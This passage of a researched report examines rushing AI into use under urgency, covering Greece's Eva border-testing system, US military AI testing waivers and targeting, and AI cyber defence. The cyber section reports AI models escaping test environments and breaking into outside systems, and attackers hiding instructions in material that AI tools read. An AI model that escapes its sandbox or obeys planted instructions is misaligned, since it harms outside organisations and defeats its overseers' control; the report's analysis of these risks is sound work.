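Eva's 42 infections would then be 1.4 times the number that random testing would have found. The method, called inverse propensity weighting, assumes that the people who took a test were similar to others of the same type. It would have failed if Eva had tested nobody in the low-risk group, because there would have been no results to scale up.

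*Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, compared Eva with random testing and with three policies that used public statistics about each traveller's country. The figures are for the peak season, from August 6 to October 1.

| Alternative policy | Infections found, as a share of Eva's | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 1.85 times as many |
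| Testing by cases per person | 69.0% | 1.45 times as many |
| Testing by deaths per person | 72.7% | 1.37 times as many |
| Testing by share of positive tests | 79.7% | 1.25 times as many |

Random testing would have needed 85% more tests to find as many infections as Greece's AI system did, in a summer when the country could not buy more laboratory capacity. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 120% more.

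The lower rows are the harder test, because any government could have looked up a country's case numbers. Eva still did better, probably because it measured infection among the travellers themselves, and people who fly to Greece for a holiday differ from those who get tested at home. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the travellers tend to be younger, richer and more willing to take risks.

Targeting helps most when tests are scarce, so Eva's advantage shrank in October, when there were fewer tourists and Greece could test a larger share of them. Eva then found 1.36 times as many infections as random testing would have, and only 1.09 to 1.15 times as many as the policies that used public statistics.

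The estimates of Eva's performance come from its designers, and they measure infections found at the border, not illnesses or deaths prevented. Eva also missed most infected travellers, who then entered the country. Testing one arrival in six at random would find about one infection in six, so finding an estimated 1.85 times as many means Eva caught about 31%. Greece went back into lockdown at the end of the season, but that doesn't show how much worse the autumn would have been without Eva.

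### Why Eva could succeed without prior proof

Eva was unready when Greece started using it, since nobody had used anything like it at a country's borders. Requiring a long trial first would have kept it out of use for the whole summer. Early use made sense because the Greek government would learn quickly whether Eva was working and would lose little if it wasn't.

Test results arrived within two days, so a bad estimate was soon corrected. The chest-image models had no such correction. Their developers trained them on old collections of uncertain origin, and most never tested them on patients from anywhere else. The Epic index's training data was years old, but every hospital knew which patients went to intensive care and could have checked the scores against those outcomes each week, as Michigan did because it already had the means.

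Eva's mistakes also had limited consequences. If it underestimated the risk from a region, some infected people entered untested, as many would have under random testing, and if it overestimated the risk, some healthy people had an unnecessary swab. The government could have returned to random testing the next morning, whereas the algorithm that graded England's cancelled school exams in 2020 issued a whole year's results at once. A chest-image model that wrongly cleared a patient could have led staff to place an infected person in a ward of vulnerable people, and switching off the software afterwards would not have reversed the exposure.

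Part of the contrast comes from the tasks. A laboratory can establish within days whether a traveller has the virus. Finding out whether a patient would have got worse without extra care is much harder, because the care changes the outcome. Eva's method would not transfer easily to an intensive care unit, and one success is weak evidence for a general rule. Eva also depended on Greece's 120 teams of nurses and doctors to take the samples and 32 laboratories to process them. If they had been slower, Eva would have been learning from outdated results.

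### What has changed since

In 2021 there was no standard way to evaluate AI in health care. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) found that most countries had not yet formalised rules for assessing its safety and effectiveness, and that several guidelines were still in preparation. Two have since appeared: DECIDE-AI in 2022, for early studies of AI in live clinical use, and TRIPOD+AI in 2024, for prediction models. They list what researchers should report, such as where the patients came from and how the team handled missing data. Reporting these details would make many of the faults in the pandemic papers easier to spot, but reporting guidelines cannot stop a hospital from using a model that has never been properly tested.

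Researchers have also begun to compare competing models on the same patients, which hardly anyone did in 2020. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* tested models from the review by Wynants and colleagues on 46,914 patients from 18 countries. Edelson, Krumholz and Rhodes (2024) compared the Epic index with two other commercial AI scores and three simple public ones at seven hospitals, using records from March 2019 to November 2023. Hospitals can now use such studies to learn whether a free score would serve them as well as a commercial one.

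## How has wartime urgency changed the testing of military AI?

The US military now treats testing as one of the obstacles to using AI and lets officials waive much of it. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out this policy on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo gives no estimate of either risk.

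In a memo, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, alongside security approvals, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's AI office must get suppliers' latest models to troops within 30 days of public release. The office will track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the memo does not require a separate count of errors.

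The same instructions cover both a project that gives commercial chatbots to three million military and civilian staff and one that develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A wrong answer about a target may kill the wrong people, which is far more serious than the lost time a chatbot's mistake may cause.

The 30-day target leaves little time for the existing checks. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a study of how the services buy AI, US Navy officer Courtney (2026) reports that permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. In the Army, permission for an office network doesn't extend to devices in the field. The board can speed up individual cases, but Courtney points out that it acts only after a delay has occurred and creates no standard way to approve new models quickly.

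### Which checks survive?

The board's power stops at requirements that Congress has written into law.

| Check | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing of major weapons, overseen by the Pentagon's test office | Statute | No |
| A department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures | Statute | No |
| Notice to Congress of any waiver for autonomous weapons | Statute | No |
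| Senior officials' review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, but the deputy secretary can waive most of it |
| Testing on data independent of the contractor's training data | Department manual | Yes, on the memo's wording |

The manual's rule on test data is the military counterpart of external validation, and it is among the easiest checks to remove.

The statutory checks also have gaps. The law on realistic testing covers programs above certain cost thresholds and others that officials designate as major, so it may never cover a commercial language model that the military buys by subscription. The defence act that became law on December 18, 2025, three weeks before the memo, requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop the assessment framework. Until the team finishes, there is no common standard for assessing models.

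*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 article from George Washington University's law faculty, argues that the memo turns oversight from the default into a negotiable exception. The waiver for autonomous weapons dates from 2012, but a board that meets monthly to remove barriers makes waivers routine, and a program manager who wants to keep a test may now have to defend it. The article also argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the staff who buy the military's equipment, leaving fewer people to judge which waivers are safe. It is unclear how many waivers the board has granted, or for which systems.

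### Is a standing rivalry an acute crisis?

Hegseth described a race that would last "for the foreseeable future", not a sudden emergency. The memo's instruction to act "as if" at war implies that its reasoning did not depend on an actual war.

The length of the emergency matters to the calculation. Suppose the crisis in the earlier triage example lasts 200 weeks instead of 20, with everything else unchanged:

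Test first = 196 × 0.4 × 20 = 1,568 lives saved

Start at once, withdraw if bad = (200 × 0.4 × 20) − (4 × 0.6 × 10) = 1,576 lives saved

A long rivalry strengthens the case for testing first. Starting at once still saves only eight more lives, but a bad tool that nobody withdraws does harm for 196 more weeks instead of 16. Testing first becomes the better choice if withdrawal fails more than about 0.7% of the time, compared with 8% in the short crisis.

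The best reply is that each model has a short useful life, even if the rivalry is long. If a better model arrives every 20 weeks, an approval that takes three to six months uses up most or all of that time. This is a good reason to speed up approvals but a weaker reason to skip testing, because the four-week test in the example would fit within Hegseth's 30 days.

The United States began attacking Iran on February 28, seven weeks after the memo. Commanders could reasonably say that waiting until then to introduce new tools would have been too late, but the weeks before a war are also the easiest time to test them.

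### The argument for speed

Enemies adapt, so a weapon that passed its tests last year may fail this year. Hegseth wanted soldiers to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". In that view, a long test gives misleading results because the enemy has changed tactics by the time it ends.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how volunteers began the Ukrainian battlefield software Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers then added functions as troops needed them, including drone coordination, messaging and AI analysis of live video. The paper argues that Russia is learning from every use of its autonomous drones and that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture."

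But the paper recommends that US forces learn in their own training and exercises, and systematically evaluate where a system fails. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, though Russia has come closest. One Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

Soldiers can learn from using a system in the field only when they can observe the results. A drone crew usually sees whether its drone hit the vehicle, much as Greece's border system received a traveller's infection result within two days. But an analyst who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside.

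### Fewer people to do the testing

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created it over concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers lacked the information they needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and blamed them for slowing the delivery of weapons.

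The order cut the office's staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO.

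GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The cyber team is back to nine of its original 10 posts, but the land warfare team has five of its original 19. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to that drop, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it.

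In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said that cuts to the Pentagon's testing office could speed up weapons delivery but might remove independent oversight. A military service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass its tests. GAO asked whether Congress needs to require the office to oversee programs on a faster purchasing track, where an urgent AI project might well end up.

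### The urgent-need waiver for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, resist enemy manipulation, and let people stop them. Operators also need adequate training and controls they can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

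The deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The outlet also reported a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed little since.

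Congress has made secret waivers harder. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The duty also applies under any successor to Directive 3000.09. But the notice can come a month after the waiver and be partly classified, and Congress set no limit on how long a waiver can last.

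In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on June 5 that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires testing and gives agencies 120 days to develop standard test methods. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's several layers of review before deployment and assumes safety work can be done alongside deployment. The update was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

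Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite of the military's AI policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous update, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the military could be trusted to put reliability first, but he wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human judgement over the use of force.

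A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the directive's review a statutory requirement, outside the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

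Even a strict version of the directive might not cover much of the AI that armies use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human action, and officials usually apply that definition to drones and munitions. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve can fall outside the definition even if it influences thousands of strikes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

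Human approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has little time and has learned to trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing both Tornado crew members and the F/A-18 pilot. Patriot did not use modern machine learning, but its software classified objects on the radar and flagged threats for the crew.

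A British military inquiry found that the system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed too. Haste also contributed, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could not see the full picture of the airspace without it.

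The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate could produce a fatal false alarm. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

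Exercises had already shown that the friend-or-foe system performed poorly, and the military went to war without fixing it, so more testing alone would not have solved the problem.

### Israel's Lavender system

Israeli intelligence officers have described a much larger use of machine recommendations in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

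By their account, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If this positive predictive value held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked in error.

The figure may not have held. Officers said the army changed the threshold for counting someone as a militant, and that a looser threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Checking a sample at one threshold gives little information about the error rate at another. One person who had worked with the data science team was troubled that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of the system's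 mistakes as correct.

Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. A check that brief could not have caught most errors about whether a man was a militant.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It said its systems help analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The officers spoke anonymously and the army has not published its validation data, so outsiders cannot confirm the 90% figure or learn how many people died because of the system's errors.

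### The war with Iran

US forces used AI on a large scale to choose targets in the campaign that began on February 28, 2026. They relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help select weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

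On that first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. US military investigators preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the strike had killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Officials told The New York Times (2026) that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

Public evidence about the deadly strike on a school in Iran points to human error and problems with records more than to a fault in the AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed and recorded the changes years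 earlier, but that the note was missed and the military's systems did not share data.

Urgency may still have contributed. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, which leaves less time for someone to notice that a record is old. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials overrode a technical objection to the data, and testing the AI model would not have prevented that.

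Maven's published accuracy figures measure how well it identifies objects. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts correctly identified 84% overall. The system has changed since then, but more accurate identification would not have helped at Minab if the target list was out of date. A useful test would run the whole targeting process at wartime speed on sites whose use has changed, such as a barracks that is now a school, and count how many the staff remove from the list.

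## How strong is the case for rushing AI into cyber defence?

The case is strong for using AI to find weaknesses and draft repairs, but much weaker for letting it change live systems by itself. Attackers were already using AI in 2026, so the urgency was more concrete than in a long military rivalry. But defensive tools work on systems that hospitals and utilities depend on, and a bad repair can stop a service just as an attack can.

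### How the emergency developed

On June 22, 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). Three months later, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but there was still no comparable rise in attacks.

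On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, to search networks for a way in. The agents worked faster than people and cost little to run.

The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named no victims, but earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated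 AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

It is unclear how many of these attacks succeeded or how much damage they did. Officials therefore know that delay does harm but can't say how much.

### Thirty days to expand AI defences

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, before most of this evidence existed. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would expand AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA also had to make these tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these operators would get access to frontier models with advanced cyber abilities.

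The order does not require anyone to test a defensive tool before a hospital uses it. It does direct officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, but a model powerful enough to score highly on such a benchmark might still be unable to repair a hospital's network without shutting down the patient records.

CISA issued its first directive within eight days. It requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria: it is exposed to the internet, gives an attacker total control, can be exploited automatically and is already being used by attackers. They must also check whether an attacker has already used the flaw against them. Agencies have until December 7 to adopt this timetable, which they can meet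 with or without AI.

The order also called for a clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of essential services would share information about software flaws. The White House announced it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the 30-day deadline. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its job as pooling and ranking flaws and coordinating the fixes. By August, experts thought the government's promises for it were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The order requires the clearinghouse to confirm that reported flaws are real, but not that a fix is safe to install in a water plant.

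It is unclear how many rural hospitals, banks or utilities have gained access to a frontier model through the order. CISA also has fewer people to help them. The administration had cut the agency's staff by about a third the year before, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026).

### The call for a "global surge"

On August 27, more than 100 companies and other organisations published OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asked for a "global surge" in cyber defence. The signatories asked every organisation to treat security with the urgency of a major incident, governments to pay for defence where essential services lacked staff or money, and AI companies to provide models, funding and hands-on help.

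The letter covers testing in more detail than the executive order does. Its signatories ask organisations to check that fixes work "without disrupting essential services". If a system cannot be patched safely, they recommend protecting it in other ways and checking that the protection works. They also want security companies to measure progress partly by whether fixes work. But they don't say how long a test should last, who should carry it out or what result should stop an installation.

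Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. A hospital could not tell from the letter what help to expect or when.

### What a defensive AI does

"Defensive AI" covers several jobs with very different risks. Repairing a weakness means finding it, then proposing, testing and installing a fix. AI can also help contain an attack that has already begun.

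| Step | What the AI does | How a mistake could stop a service |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Searches code and settings for weaknesses | A scan could crash old equipment, such as a pump controller |
| Propose a fix | Writes new code or suggests a new setting | Nothing stops yet, but a reviewer in a hurry could approve a harmful change |
| Test the fix | Tries the change on a copy of the system | The copy may lack an old machine that the change will break |
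| Install the fix | Changes the live system | Staff could lose access to records, or a laboratory could lose its link to the wards |
| Contain an attack | Isolates a computer or cancels a login | A false alarm could cut off a machine that nurses need |

As with the Epic score, a model that is ready for one of these jobs may not be ready for another.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. The cause was an ordinary programming error rather than an AI mistake, but an AI that installed its own fixes could cause the same kind of failure.

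CrowdStrike explained the error in a root cause analysis that August. A new detection feature expected 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had not revealed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st place. The July update was the first to check for a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read data that did not exist and Windows crashed. An automatic checker should have blocked the update but was also faulty.

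CrowdStrike had trusted the checker, its March tests of the feature and several earlier updates that had caused no trouble. It skipped a staged release, which would have sent the update to a few machines first to check for problems. The company already released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could delay them. But it sent small updates about new attack techniques to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods quickly.

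CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Withdrawal, in the sense used in the earlier triage example, had failed for those machines.

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of machines and waited an hour:

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000 machines affected

If CrowdStrike had first released the update to 0.1% of machines, 8,500 would have crashed. The crashes began almost immediately, so an hour's delay before the wider release would have been long enough to notice them, though the other machines would have lacked the new detection rule during that time. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these updates and gave customers more control over them.

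An hour's wait would not catch every fault. A fix that damages a hospital's weekly backup might look harmless for days. The first group also has to include the critical kinds of machine, since a trial on office laptops would not reveal a problem with a hospital's blood analysers.

### How long should a fix wait?

Attackers can strike while a hospital is testing, so waiting has a cost too. Suppose that a fix has a 2% chance of stopping a hospital's records system for one day, and that a one-day test would catch the problem. An attack through the unfixed flaw would stop the system for 10 days. The average loss of service is:

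Install at once = 0.02 × 1 day = 0.02 days

Test for a day first = chance of an attack that day × 10 days

These are equal when the chance of an attack that day is 0.2%. If an attack is more likely than that, the hospital should install the fix at once. If a bad fix would also take 10 days to undo, the threshold rises to 2%. As in the triage example, haste is safer when staff can undo a mistake quickly.

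CISA's three-day limit fits this reasoning because it applies to flaws that attackers are already using. For a flaw on a computer with no internet connection, the chance of an attack tomorrow may be far below one in 500, and the hospital has time for a longer test.

The calculation covers only one hospital. If a supplier sends the same bad fix to every hospital in a region, ambulances have nowhere else to take patients, so the total harm could be much greater than if the hospitals had failed separately.

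Hospitals also have more fixes to install than before. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If a hospital installs 100 separate fixes and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. When AI finds flaws faster, the people who test and install the fixes have more work.

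### Is autonomous defence ready?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that defensive agents were not ready to be relied on. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it breaks in, but a defensive agent often gets none when it succeeds, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. A bad firewall rule can also cause the outage it was meant to prevent, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

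His view carries weight because the NCSC wants autonomous defence to succeed. It is developing a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and respond to attacks across government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable, explainable AI among the things the system will need. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problems.

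Until then, Chismon suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC offers a framework for judging other jobs by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether staff can reverse it. CrowdStrike's update would have done badly on most of these criteria. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the centre's guidance that an AI agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

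The FBI puts more emphasis on speed. It wants organisations to cancel stolen logins and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review each action afterwards. An attack that takes minutes may be over before anyone has read the alert, so acting automatically is reasonable when staff can quickly undo the action. It also doesn't require a frontier model. A hospital can write a fixed rule for isolating a laptop, rehearse it and exempt the machines that keep patients alive.

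The FBI is stricter about AI tools that read emails, invoices or other outside material. Attackers can hide instructions in that material, so the FBI wants these tools blocked from changing records or system settings unless a person approves. The restriction matters for cyber defence because a tool that investigates attacks has to read what attackers have written.

### When tests reached real systems

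AI companies had trouble containing their models during security tests that summer. In July, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Crellin reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests. In most cases, the models used basic methods to get in.

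Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, so it did not blame the incidents on the faulty set-up alone.

These tests show that experienced developers can be wrong about which systems a model can reach. A hospital with a small technical staff could make the same mistake, and it would be giving the agent access to live systems on purpose. The tests measured attacking ability, so they don't show how often a defensive agent would damage a hospital's network.

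Known precautions can reduce the risk. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommends monitoring AI agents, limiting their permissions and watching for unusual behaviour. Hartman accepts that these controls make the agents somewhat slower and less capable. An organisation in a hurry is likely to resent these limits most, although it may also have the least time to repair a mistake.

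### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried a more gradual approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software first. Companies that know their code well can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and test a fix before customers receive it.

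The benefit to defenders is still uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders first need to find flaws, although knowing which ones an attacker could exploit helps them decide what to fix.

The head start was also short. On June 9, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A large software company can fix a lot in two months, but its customers still have to install the fixes, and a small utility may take much longer to do so. Executive Order 14409 sets up a similar voluntary arrangement, in which the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it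 to other trusted partners.

Restricting access to a model limits who can use it for attacks, but doesn't show whether the chosen defenders can use it safely. Glasswing would be a better guide for rural hospitals if its members published how many proposed fixes failed and how many caused an outage.

### Would ordinary precautions be enough?

The NCSC's evidence weakens the case for haste. In November it said that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Attackers were finding forgotten passwords and unprotected connections more quickly, it said, but were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. Their attacks were also "noisy", or easy to detect. An organisation can deal with these weaknesses by installing existing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and disconnecting systems that don't need the internet.

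The centre can judge only the attacks it knows about, however, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. Evidence also emerged a week later that good practice might not be enough for long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network that followed many recommended defences and had no deliberate way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, with their safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A successful attempt typically cost $168 with the newer model.

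The test network had no security team and was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it expects freely available models to reach similar ability during 2027, and it now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours. Organisations that start now have some months to test defensive tools.

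Many of the companies that signed the August letter sell AI models, cloud services or security products, so they would profit from a surge in spending. Some security specialists also distrust AI companies' warnings. Johnson reports that Anthropic's chief executive predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. A former head of the NCSC called this "not a credible warning" because it came without an explanation of how the swarm would spread, survive or avoid the police.

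The signatories answer part of this criticism in the letter. They name old flaws, weak logins and unpatched software as the main problems, much as the NCSC does, and argue that these have gone unfixed for years because security teams lack people and money. AI could do some of that work more cheaply. The signatories also recommend cheaper models for most jobs, which makes the letter look less like a simple sales pitch for the newest ones. The government agencies that issued similar warnings have no products to sell.

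This reply is a reason to give small organisations more help, but not to skip tests. A rural hospital with nobody to install ordinary updates probably has nobody to supervise an AI agent either. A technician shared among several hospitals could start fixing the old weaknesses straight away, and later try an AI tool's fixes at one hospital before applying them at the others.

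## What happened to technical staff and suppliers who objected?

In all four health and education emergencies described here, the people in charge went ahead despite technical warnings, and most of what the objectors said turned out to be right. In a fifth case, the Pentagon rejected a limit that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its models, then barred the company from defence work. Nobody has yet tested whether that limit was right.

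### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, a new strain of flu killed a young recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It seemed related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, proposed vaccinating the whole country before the next winter.

The most useful objection came from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, who suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus turned up again. He pointed out that nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

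Sencer heard the suggestion but left it out of the options he sent to his superiors. A later health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the programme. They wrote in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Nobody asked the experts for a number at the time. President Gerald Ford did ask a room of leading scientists whether anyone disagreed with the plan, and nobody spoke.

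Ford announced the programme on March 24. Sencer had a serious argument for it. Flu can cross a country in weeks, but vaccinating everyone would take months. If the virus had returned, a vaccine still in storage might have come too late for many people.

The virus did not return. Vaccinations began in October, and about 45 million people had been vaccinated by mid-December, when the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Testing would have been very unlikely to reveal this, because even a trial of 10,000 people would have had only about a one in 10 chance of including an extra case. Waiting for the virus to return before vaccinating people would have avoided the harm even if nobody had foreseen it.

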